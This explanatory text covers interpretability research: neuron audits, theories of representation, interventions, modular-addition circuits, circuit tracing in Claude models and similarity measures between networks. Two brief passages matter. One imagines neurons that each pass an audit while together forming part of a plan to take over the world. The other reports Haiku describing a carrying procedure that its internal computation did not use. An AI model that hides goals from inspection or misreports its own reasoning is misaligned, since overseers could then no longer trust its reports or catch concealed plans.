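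Cammarata blames InceptionV1's architecture for many of its messiest neurons. The researchers who first studied the network could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata trained a version with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and he judges 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer to be easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that neurons in a smaller network will mix unrelated things, but he found that they covered broader categories instead. For example, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while a larger network had a separate neuron for each kind.

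His own explanation for neurons that detect several things is *recursive generalization*. During training, a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call this mixture arbitrary.

Cammarata's main evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The audit counts *poles*, which are the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activations. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

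### What the percentages count

Press reports compare these figures with the 1.7% of neurons that the OpenAI project interpreted in 2023. The blogger thezvi objects in *I Can See Everything* that 1.7% and 90% are not directly comparable, most obviously because they come from different models.

Hindustan Times gives a pair of figures that avoids this problem. In a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, the model used in 2023, Cammarata now reckons that about 70% have one main meaning. Chance can't explain such a big difference, since the margin of error for a sample of 500 is only about four percentage points. But the two figures answer different questions:

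| Model and year | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | An explanation predicted the neuron's activations with a score above 0.7 | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | The neuron had one main meaning | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | One pole of a neuron had one main job | about 90% |

The 2023 test scored predictions of how active the neuron would be at each token. Under the 2026 judgement, a neuron can have one main meaning even if nobody can predict how strongly it responds, or if it also responds weakly to other things. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the *Titanic* that also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Because of those weak responses, a short explanation such as "the *Titanic*" could score poorly in the 2023 test, but the neuron would still pass in 2026.

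The tools also improved. GPT-4 wrote the explanations in 2023, and Cammarata had much stronger AI systems to help him in 2026. Some of the increase therefore probably comes from better explanations and some from a looser standard. Scoring the new explanations by the 2023 method would show how much comes from each.

Counting poles also makes the Qwen figure look higher. A neuron with one function at its positive pole and an unrelated function at its negative pole counts as two successes. If 90% of poles pass, and a neuron's two poles pass independently, both pass in only 81% of neurons.

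Cammarata acknowledges in a footnote that the share depends on how weak activations are treated and on what counts as "one thing", and says he included a number mainly because early readers wanted one. He thinks the reason things share a neuron matters more than the number.

That question is hard to judge fairly, because a clever reader can find a common theme in almost any collection. He describes a neuron in a frontier model that responded to "pr", to encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses, he found that they contained "pr" words. This is good evidence, because nobody could have adjusted the decoding to fit the theme. "Things connected with voyages" is a much more flexible theme. Someone could measure the risk of finding false themes by mixing the top inputs of unrelated neurons and counting how often the judge still found one main job. A copy of Qwen3-32B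 with random weights would be a second comparison.

### The dispute over the essay

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as reported in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. According to the footnote, which partly answers this objection, the definition is indeed flexible, but not much depends on it.

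Nanda's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that people may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that, in combination with one for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. Each neuron could pass the audit, because reading them one at a time would not reveal the plan.

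*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because knowing what excites a neuron is a small part of knowing how the network uses it. Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

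Cammarata works for Goodfire, which develops technology for steering the training of AI models, as described in its *intentional design*. Investors valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February 2026, and the company benefits if customers believe that people can read a model's internals. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and leaves the details of the language-model results to a companion paper. He was still promising that paper on 20 October. Outsiders can examine his examples, but they can't examine the audit without those details.

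Two other studies offer some independent support for parts of the argument. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a transformer's ordinary neurons are as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder's. On this measure, translating neurons into autoencoder features has no advantage. But sparsity is about how few units are needed, and a small set of neurons could still be hard to interpret.

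*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looked for groups of neurons that work together in Llama-3.1-8B, without specifying their functions in advance. It found thousands, with functions such as grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic. For 10.3% of new prompts, at least one layer had a group of at most 128 neurons, out of 14,336, that passed tests of whether it was necessary and sufficient for the behaviour within that layer. No group passed for the other 89.7% of prompts, so Nanda's concern about combinations could still apply to them.

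Researchers seem to have given up on neurons too early. There is good evidence that neuron 4e:55 is not an example of arbitrary packing, because the new description of it predicts responses that the old one did not. The evidence that large language models contain little or no superposition is much weaker, since it rests on an unpublished audit with a flexible standard. Even a complete list of what excites each neuron would not explain how the neurons work together.

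### When a pattern represents something

Neuron 4e:55 correlates with cats, cars and V shapes, so the dispute about it raises the old philosophical question of what makes an internal state stand for one thing and not another. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies the philosophical debate to neural networks.

Suppose that a brain state occurs whenever a person sees a dog, but that a horse on a dark night can also cause it. We would like to say that the state represents dogs and that the person has mistaken the horse for a dog. But if a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "dog, or horse in the dark", and there was no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*. It applies to every reading based on correlation alone, whether from top inputs, a probe or an autoencoder, because the correlation includes the cases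 we would want to call errors.

One influential answer ties a state's content to its function. On Ruth Millikan's view, a state represents what it evolved to help the organism respond to. The dog state is for dealing with dogs, so a horse that triggers it causes an error. A state's function depends partly on its *consumers*, the later parts of the system that use it. Applying this view to 4e:55 means studying how later layers use its activation. "V shape" is the better reading if they use it to recognise any pointed outline, but the old description was more accurate if they use it only to decide between labels for cats and cars.

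Networks did not evolve, which is a problem for any theory that explains representation by evolutionary history. Donald Davidson imagined a man whom lightning creates by accident in a swamp, identical to an ordinary person but without a past. Nicholas Shea accepts that this "Swampman" would represent nothing definite at first, but Swampman's internal states could acquire content as he learned from feedback and began to succeed because of those states. In Shea's theory, functions can come from learning or design as well as from evolution. A trained network therefore has functions in this sense, and so might the Breakout network whose weights GPT-6 Astra wrote directly.

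Following Landau and Keren, we can say that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if later parts of the network use it because it carries that information, and if this use helps explain why the network succeeds at its task, or why it fails when the pattern is wrong. Activations in a transformer with random weights meet only the first condition. An autoencoder can find a direction for "Paris" in them, but the network doesn't succeed at any task by using that direction. A probe with high selectivity also establishes only the first condition, and testing the second usually requires an intervention.

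These conditions don't always lead to a single reading. If A learned only from the four original inputs, the conditions don't determine whether its second hidden neuron stands for "both inputs are 1" or "the sum exceeds 1", because the two readings agree on all four. Suppose the training data had also included (2, 0), where the neuron is active and A outputs 0. If the correct answer there was 0, the neuron's activity would have helped to produce it, and "the sum exceeds 1" would be the better reading. If the correct answer was 2, the neuron's activity would have caused the error.

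## Interventions on internal mechanisms

An activation can track a property perfectly without affecting anything the network does. Suppose network A, one of the two exclusive-or networks, had a third hidden neuron identical to its second but with an outgoing weight of 0. The two neurons would have the same activation on every input, so we couldn't tell them apart by recording or probing their activations. We could tell them apart by switching them off one at a time, because A outputs 2 instead of 0 at (1, 1) without the second neuron, but its outputs stay the same without the third.

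In A, we could also answer this from the outgoing weights, but a part of a large model can affect the output along thousands of paths, so it is usually easier to change the part and see what happens. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) similarly divides research on mechanisms into methods based on observation and methods based on intervention.

### Removal, patching and steering

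*Removal*, also called ablation, replaces a part's activation with a constant, usually 0 or the part's average over many inputs. *Activation patching* replaces it with the activation the same part had when the network processed a different input. *Steering* pushes an activation to a value that the researcher chooses. Here is what each does to A's output at (1, 1):

| Change during A's run on (1, 1) | Hidden activations | Output |
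|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1 | 0 |
| Remove the second neuron (set it to 0) | 2, 0 | 2 |
| Patch the first neuron from a run on (0, 1) | 1, 1 | −1 |
| Patch the second neuron from a run on (0, 1) | 2, 0 | 2 |
| Patch both neurons from a run on (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Steer the second neuron to 0.5 | 2, 0.5 | 1 |

Researchers often score a patch by how far it moves the output towards that of the other run:

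recovery = (patched output − original output) / (other run's output − original output)

A part that carried the whole difference between the two inputs would score 1. Patching both of A's hidden neurons scores 1, but patching the first alone scores −1 and patching the second alone scores 2. Barez and colleagues warn that scores outside the range from 0 to 1 can occur and are awkward to interpret. They occur in A because the output depends on how the two neurons combine, so neither neuron has its own separate share of the answer.

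The table also shows a general weakness of interventions, which is that they can put a network into a state it never enters in use. Steering gave the output 1 by changing A's hidden activations to 2 and 0.5, which no input can produce because the second neuron is at 1 whenever the first is at 2. Removing or patching a single neuron also put the network into a state that no input can produce.

The result also depends on which constant we use. If we remove A's second neuron by setting it to 0, the network still gives the right answer on every original input except (1, 1), so the neuron seems to matter only there. If we set it to 0.25, its average over the four inputs, every output changes.

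The best-known example of steering comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active for the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they fixed its strength at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, take this as evidence that the model uses the feature to generate its output, and that the feature doesn't merely correlate with it. The experiment shows that the feature can change the output, but it is weaker evidence about what the feature does at ordinary strength. Removing the feature before asking the model about famous bridges would test that more directly.

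### Necessary and sufficient parts

Barez and colleagues call a circuit *necessary* for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour worse, and *sufficient* if the behaviour survives when researchers overwrite everything outside the circuit with activations from a different input. Steering, which tests neither property, shows that changing one part of the network is enough to produce some output, but the network may normally produce that output in a different way.

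Few circuits are small, necessary and sufficient at once. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. One reason is redundancy. If two parts compute the same thing and the network uses the larger of the two results, removing either part changes nothing. A researcher who tested one part at a time would conclude that neither was necessary, although removing both would ruin the answer.

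In a stricter kind of test, researchers work out which changes should make no difference if an explanation is true. If a network's output depends only on the sum of its inputs, we should be able to copy all the hidden activations from a run on (0.5, 0.5) into a run on (1, 0) without changing the output. The output stays at 1 in A but drops from 1 to 0 in B, the other exclusive-or network, so the explanation is false for B. In *causal scrubbing*, researchers systematically make the replacements that should be harmless under an explanation and check whether the behaviour is preserved.

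### A network that adds on a clock face

The clearest case in which an explanation passed such tests is a small transformer that does modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. People do this with p = 12 when they work out that three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. It saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and learned to answer nearly all the others correctly. (Nanda is the researcher who later criticised Cammarata's essay on neurons.)

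Their explanation is that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by adding angles. For inputs a and b, it computes the sines and cosines of 2πka/p and 2πkb/p, where k is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie. It then combines them using identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and scores each candidate answer c by

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

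where the sum runs over several values of k. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, and for the right answer every term does so.

With p = 5, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 4, each step round the circle is 72 degrees, so 3 lies at 216 degrees and 4 at 288. These angles add up to 504 degrees. Subtracting a full turn leaves 144, the position of 2. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.31, and 0 and 4 score −0.81.

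With 113 numbers on the circle and k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so a little noise could change the result. The network instead used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

This formula accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. A good fit is only a correlation, so Nanda and colleagues also tested the explanation by removing parts of the scores and activations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much higher, while removing everything except the five frequencies lowered it by 70%. They also found ten directions in the neurons' activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Removing these directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 (ln 113) that a network would get by giving every answer the same probability.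 Keeping only these directions halved the loss.

The researchers also replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons with short formulas, each using a single frequency, and accuracy did not change. For this network, then, the five frequencies are necessary and sufficient, and the explanation covers the intermediate steps as well as the result.

Reaching this understanding took a great deal of manual work on a network that performs only one task. Researchers were still filling in details three years later, when *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) examined how a similar two-layer network turns its waves into precise answers.

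### The same answers by another procedure

Other networks learn the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many small networks on addition modulo 59. Some used the procedure just described, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. Others were just as accurate but used a different procedure, called the Pizza. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes the Clock as adding angles and the Pizza as adding vectors.

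A Pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between the two inputs. In the example with p = 5, the point halfway between 3 and 4 lies inside the circle in the direction of 252 degrees. Doubling this direction gives 504 degrees, so the midpoint's direction is enough to identify the answer 2. Its distance from the centre depends on how far apart the inputs are, and this adds a factor to the scores:

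Clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Three pairs that add up to 2 modulo 5 show the difference:

| Inputs | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 0.31 |

Both procedures give 2 the highest score for each pair. An observer could tell which procedure the networks used by looking at their scores, but not from their answers alone.

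The Clock has to multiply numbers from one input by numbers from the other, which attention makes possible. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which two rectifiers can compute, as in network B. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained networks with different strengths of attention. Weak attention mostly led to the Pizza and strong attention to the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock.

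An intervention confirmed that Pizza and Clock networks work differently. Both kinds use several circles at once. When the researchers kept only one circle in a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely for certain differences between the inputs. Inputs with these differences lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. A Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference between the inputs.

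After this intervention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the Pizza network's scores, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. A researcher who had thought only of the Clock might have accepted 75% as a reasonable fit and attributed the rest to noise. Networks may also use procedures that nobody has thought of. Zhong and colleagues found that only about a third of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and left a detailed analysis of the others for later.

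*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the Clock and the Pizza as versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. This is compatible with the results above. Someone who wants to know what all these networks have in common may prefer the abstract description, but predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires the more detailed one.

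### Tracing circuits in a large model

Nobody has a formula like the Clock's for most of what a language model does. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Anthropic addressed this by building a substitute for the model that is easier to interpret.

The substitute replaces the small ordinary networks in the transformer's layers with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder predicts the output of a layer's small network from that network's input, so it can stand in for the computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder rebuilds its own input. Each of the transcoder's features reads from one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones. As with a sparse autoencoder, training favours few active features. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, the team used a transcoder with 30 million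 features.

The substitute often behaves differently from the model. The best substitute for a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next token as that model for 50% of prompts in a varied set that excluded the easiest ones. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore give the substitute the attention patterns from the model's own run, and use that run to correct the transcoder's errors at each layer. These corrections guarantee that the substitute's output matches the model's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two work the same way.

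With the attention patterns fixed, each feature's direct influence on a later feature is its strength multiplied by a weight. The researchers draw the features as points and the influences as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so an automatic procedure cuts the number of points to about a tenth, which loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of points may remain, and researchers sort them by hand into groups with similar roles.

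Researchers treat the finished diagram as a hypothesis about the model and test it by changing features in the model itself. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered "Austin". In the diagram, features for Texas came between those for Dallas and those for Austin. The researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, this swap should not have worked. The diagram also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas.

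They also studied how Haiku writes rhyming verse. Haiku outputs one token at a time, so it could in principle start a line before its internal state favours any particular rhyme. Given a first line ending in "grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, both the rhyme word and the words leading up to it changed. In 25 other poems, they switched on features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the next line with that word in 70% of cases.

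The 70% result shows that features at the line break can determine how the line ends, but not how often they do so without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, and they don't know whether the model didn't plan in the others or the transcoder missed the planning.

The other finding is that Haiku added 36 and 59 by two parallel routes. One estimated the sum at around 92, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these give 95. When researchers asked the model how it had got its answer, its reply described the school method of carrying the 1, which did not appear in the diagram. This is direct internal evidence that, as warned earlier, a model's written explanation may not describe its computation.

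Interventions supported the division into two routes. Suppressing the features for the final digits left the estimate of size mostly intact, and suppressing the features for size left the final digit mostly intact. The specific answers were less consistent. When the team suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, from 6 and 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into the 98.

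### What circuit tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They took their published examples from that quarter, and they say that even in those cases the diagrams capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Attention accounts for part of the gap. The method takes attention patterns from the model's own run, so the diagrams show what information moved from one word to another but not why, which can hide an important step. For example, when Haiku gave the opposite of "small" in three languages, the features for "opposite" seemed to work partly by changing where the model attended.

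Some of the tests are also weaker than they look, because the researchers hold the model's activations at fixed values up to a chosen layer during an intervention. Effects before that layer must agree with the diagram, whether or not it is right. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

Another problem is that the transcoder's features can write directly to every later layer, and training rewards the transcoder for using few of them, so it might do in one step what the model does in two. The Texas swap is good evidence against this for one prompt. In general, though, if a diagram shows no intermediate step, that is poor evidence that the model has none.

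Outsiders can at least check and extend the work. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have collaborated on replications, which appear on Neuronpedia, a platform for examining model internals.

### Models with few connections

Researchers can train a model to be easier to read, rather than build a readable substitute for a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

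One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit the researchers found is small enough to draw on a page. One neuron detects that there is a quotation mark, and another registers which kind it is. A later attention component finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the text, where the model uses it to choose the closing mark. The circuit was sufficient for the task, because it still worked when the researchers replaced everything outside it with average activations. It was also necessary, because the model failed when they cut the circuit's few connections. Across their tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar loss.

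These circuits are parts of the model itself, which is an advantage over circuit tracing, where the circuits belong to a substitute model. But people don't use such sparse models. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of similar ability, and they could not keep the circuits easy to read beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They have begun to link sparse models to existing ordinary ones, but those results are preliminary. Until such links work well, a circuit in a sparse model shows one way of doing a task, and an ordinary model may do it differently, as the Clock and the Pizza illustrate.

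### Several circuits for one behaviour

The Clock and the Pizza are procedures in different networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) asked whether a single network can have several explanations that all pass the usual tests. They trained networks on simple logical tasks, such as exclusive or, and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. Many explanations passed. Different circuits in the same network could reproduce its behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. The same problem arose when they started from an algorithm and looked for a part of the network that matched it.

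For example, suppose network D runs both A and B, adds half of A's output to half of B's, and counts any total above 0.4 as a 1. On the four original inputs, either half alone gives the right answers, because it outputs 0.5 wherever the answer is 1. A researcher who found A's half would have a sufficient circuit and a correct account of how that circuit works. So would a researcher who found B's half, but the two would disagree about whether D adds its inputs or subtracts them.

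Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that this doesn't matter if each explanation lets people predict and control the network. It would matter for D, because someone who knew only about A's half, and removed it to stop D from computing exclusive or, would find that D still gave all the right answers.

A better reply is that these tests were too easy. The researcher with A's half could have checked whether it was necessary, and would have found that it was not. More varied inputs, such as (0.5, 0.5), would also have distinguished the two explanations. Many explanations can fit a network with only four possible inputs, and richer tasks should rule most of them out. But a large model also contains far more candidate circuits, and nobody has shown that the extra inputs rule out explanations faster than the extra parts add them.

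### Taking a microprocessor apart

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried neuroscience methods on a system that engineers already understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles, down to its individual transistors, and treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its "behaviours".

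"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes removing transistors from a simulated processor one at a time and checking whether each of three video games would still start. For a little under half of the transistors, removal made no difference, and for a similar number it stopped all three games. The remaining few hundred included some that were necessary only for *Donkey Kong*. Each of these performs a tiny step in something general, such as adding two binary digits, and *Donkey Kong* happened to depend on that step when the other games did not. Calling them "*Donkey Kong* transistors" because they passed the test for necessity would therefore misdescribe what they do.

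Jonas and Kording also recorded the transistors' activity and checked whether it correlated between transistors or with what was on the screen. They found plenty of structure in the data, but it did not show them how the chip is organised into parts that store numbers, add them and decode instructions.

Jonas and Kording could record all the activity in their simulated chip and repeat any experiment, but they lacked a good way to get from data to a hypothesis about how the parts work together. Researchers who study neural networks sometimes cite these same abilities as advantages over neuroscientists, but these don't provide that method.

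A more promising reply is that removing one transistor at a time is a crude intervention. A researcher who suspected that a group of transistors was an adder could replace the group with a few lines of code that add two numbers, and see whether all three games still ran. Nanda and colleagues did something similar when they replaced 433 neurons with formulas, which they could do because they had already worked out what the neurons computed. In circuit tracing, researchers have no such formulas for Haiku, so they have to train replacement parts on the model's activations and work out afterwards what those parts do.

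## Comparisons of networks trained in different ways

An intervention requires a hypothesis about what some part of a network does, but researchers can compare two networks without one. If the networks differ only in their training, any differences between their activations must come from the training. Their neurons don't correspond, however. Neuron 80 in one network may do what neuron 5 does in the other, or no single neuron may do it. Researchers therefore give both networks the same set of inputs and compare which inputs each network represents similarly.

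### Comparing layers whose neurons do not match

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) starts by recording a layer's activations for each input and measuring the distance between every pair of inputs. The resulting table of distances doesn't refer to particular neurons, so it works for layers of different sizes. The RSA score is the correlation between the two networks' tables. These are the straight-line distances between the hidden activations of A and B, the two exclusive-or networks:

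| Pair of inputs | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 2.24 | 0 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 0 | 1.41 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1 |

The correlation is −0.89, although both networks give the same four answers. B puts the pair that A puts furthest apart at a single point, and A does the same with the pair that B puts furthest apart.

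*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) uses products where RSA uses distances. We first subtract from each neuron's activations that neuron's average over all the inputs. For each pair of inputs i and j, we then multiply the matching activations and add up the results, which gives a number Kᵢⱼ for one network and Lᵢⱼ for the other. The linear form of the score is

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

and it runs from 0 to 1. In A, the average activations are 1 and 0.25, so (0, 0) becomes (−1, −0.25) and (1, 1) becomes (1, 0.75), and K for this pair is −1.1875. In B, both inputs become (−0.25, −0.25), and L is 0.125. Over all 16 combinations, including each input with itself, the products add up to 0.125 and the squares to 6.5625 and 1.25. CKA is therefore 0.125/√8.203, or 0.04.

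Studies define these scores differently. *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Luthra, Mishra and Galanti, 2025) computes both from the cosine of the angle between two lists of activations. That wouldn't work here, because the cosine is undefined when every activation is 0, as happens in both A and B.

A third score counts *shared nearest neighbours*. For each input, we find the k closest other inputs in each network, then average the fraction that the two networks share. With k = 1, A and B score 0. With k = 2, they score 0.5, which is the lowest possible score because each input has only three others to choose from, and any two pairs chosen from three have at least one member in common.

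The *participation ratio* describes a single network. It estimates how many directions the activations spread over:

participation ratio = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)² / (v₁² + v₂² + … + vₙ²)

The v's are the variances along the axes that principal component analysis finds. If all the variation lies along one axis, the ratio is 1, and if it is spread equally along n axes, the ratio is n. A's variances of 0.639 and 0.049 give a ratio of 1.15, and B's variances of 0.25 and 0.125 give 1.80.

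Adding network C, the third exclusive-or network, shows how the scores relate to one another:

| Networks | RSA | CKA | Shared nearest neighbours (k = 1) | Participation ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −0.89 | 0.04 | 0 | 1.15 and 1.80 |
| A and C | 0.93 | 0.92 | 1 | 1.15 and 1.80 |
| B and C | −0.79 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.80 and 1.80 |

A and C arrange the inputs alike because both depend only on the sum, even though their intermediate steps differ. B and C have exactly the same participation ratio but arrange the inputs very differently, so equal spread is a poor guide to which inputs are near each other.

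CKA stays the same if we reorder the neurons or multiply all the activations by the same number, but it can change if we rescale a single neuron. If we make A's second hidden neuron ten times as active and shrink its outgoing weight to compensate, the CKA between the old and new versions is only 0.82. Some differences in these scores therefore don't reflect any difference in what the networks do.

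### Small and large starting weights

One of the best-studied differences between training regimes is the size of the random starting weights. When they are small, training tends to reshape the network's representation, which is called *rich* learning. In *lazy* learning, the starting weights are large, and the network can fit its training examples through slight adjustments that leave most of the original random representation in place.

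Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, worked out why in a simplified network with no non-linear step. Its weights have a component that matters for the task, which grows during training, and a remainder that doesn't. Training never changes the remainder, because changing it wouldn't improve the score. If the useful component grows to a strength of 1, the final representation is almost entirely about the task when the remainder started at 0.01, but the remainder still dominates if it started at 10.

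They then trained ordinary non-linear networks on a version of exclusive or whose two inputs are angles. An angle counts as 1 on one half of the circle and as 0 on the other. The network receives the sine and cosine of both angles, but only the sines matter, because the sign of the sine shows which half an angle is on. They withheld a block of angle pairs from training.

Only the rich networks gave the right answers in the withheld block. They had learned to ignore the cosines, whereas the lazy networks mixed all four numbers at random. The rich networks also had lower participation ratios across ten random seeds. In this task, the information that matters fits into two dimensions, so a network that discards everything else will have a low ratio and will also give the right answers for new angles. A low ratio is not a sign of quality in general.

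Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, tested whether a large change in representation means that a network has learned something useful. They used a table called the neural tangent kernel, which records how much a small training step on one input would change the output for another, for every pair of inputs. They measured the strength of feature learning by how much this table changed over training, calculated as 1 − CKA.

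As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels, which leaves nothing general to learn. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the strength score did not distinguish networks trained on true labels from networks trained on shuffled ones. On an artificial mathematical task, the scores differed once there were about 3,000 examples. But when they multiplied the networks' outputs by 100, the difference in strength disappeared, while the error on new inputs hardly changed.

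So a network can thoroughly reorganise its representation just to memorise noise. Göring and colleagues point out that, conversely, a network whose starting representation already suits the task can do well with little change. Both findings are consistent with the experiment with angles, in which the rich networks did learn something general. Their success came from what changed in the representation, and the strength score measures only how much the representation changed.

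### Training with and without labels

In *self-supervised* training, the objective comes from the data itself, without human labels. One common method, contrastive learning, makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping it differently. Training pulls the representations of the two copies together and pushes them away from those of other photographs. Some of those photographs may show the same kind of object, so training can also push apart the representations of two photographs of dogs.

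Luthra and colleagues compared this with a version that uses labels only to avoid pushing apart the representations of photographs of the same class. Both versions started from the same weights and saw the same photographs, altered in the same way, in the same order. In the run they illustrate, the final weights were very different, with an angle of 85.7 degrees between them, but the angle between the two networks' representations of one class was 27.8 degrees. The similarity between the networks' representations, measured by RSA and CKA, stayed high throughout training while the weights grew further apart.

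They also proved that CKA must stay high under realistic conditions. If the two centred tables differ by a fraction ρ of the size of one of them, CKA is at least (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), so a difference of 10% guarantees a CKA of at least 0.818. The guarantee gets stronger with more classes. With ten equally common classes, about a tenth of the photographs that training pushes away from a given photograph share its class. With 1,000 classes, only about a thousandth do, so using the labels to correct this makes little difference.

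This shows that comparing weights directly can badly exaggerate how different two networks are. The labelled version was designed to be close to the unlabelled one, so the result doesn't show that labels make no difference. Networks trained in the usual way, to predict the class, were less similar to the self-supervised ones.

Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, did find a large difference, using another kind of description. A network built from rectifiers divides the space of inputs into regions. Within a region the same neurons are active, and the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Network A has three regions (sums below 0, between 0 and 1, and above 1), and B has two, one on each side of the line where its inputs are equal. For larger networks, Muthivhi and van Zyl counted the regions on a flat slice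 through three images. Here are some of their results for two sets of small pictures, one of handwritten digits and one of clothes:

| Training method | Labels? | Digits: accuracy | Digits: regions | Clothes: accuracy | Clothes: regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | yes | 88.0% | 12,817 | 80.1% | 78,178 |
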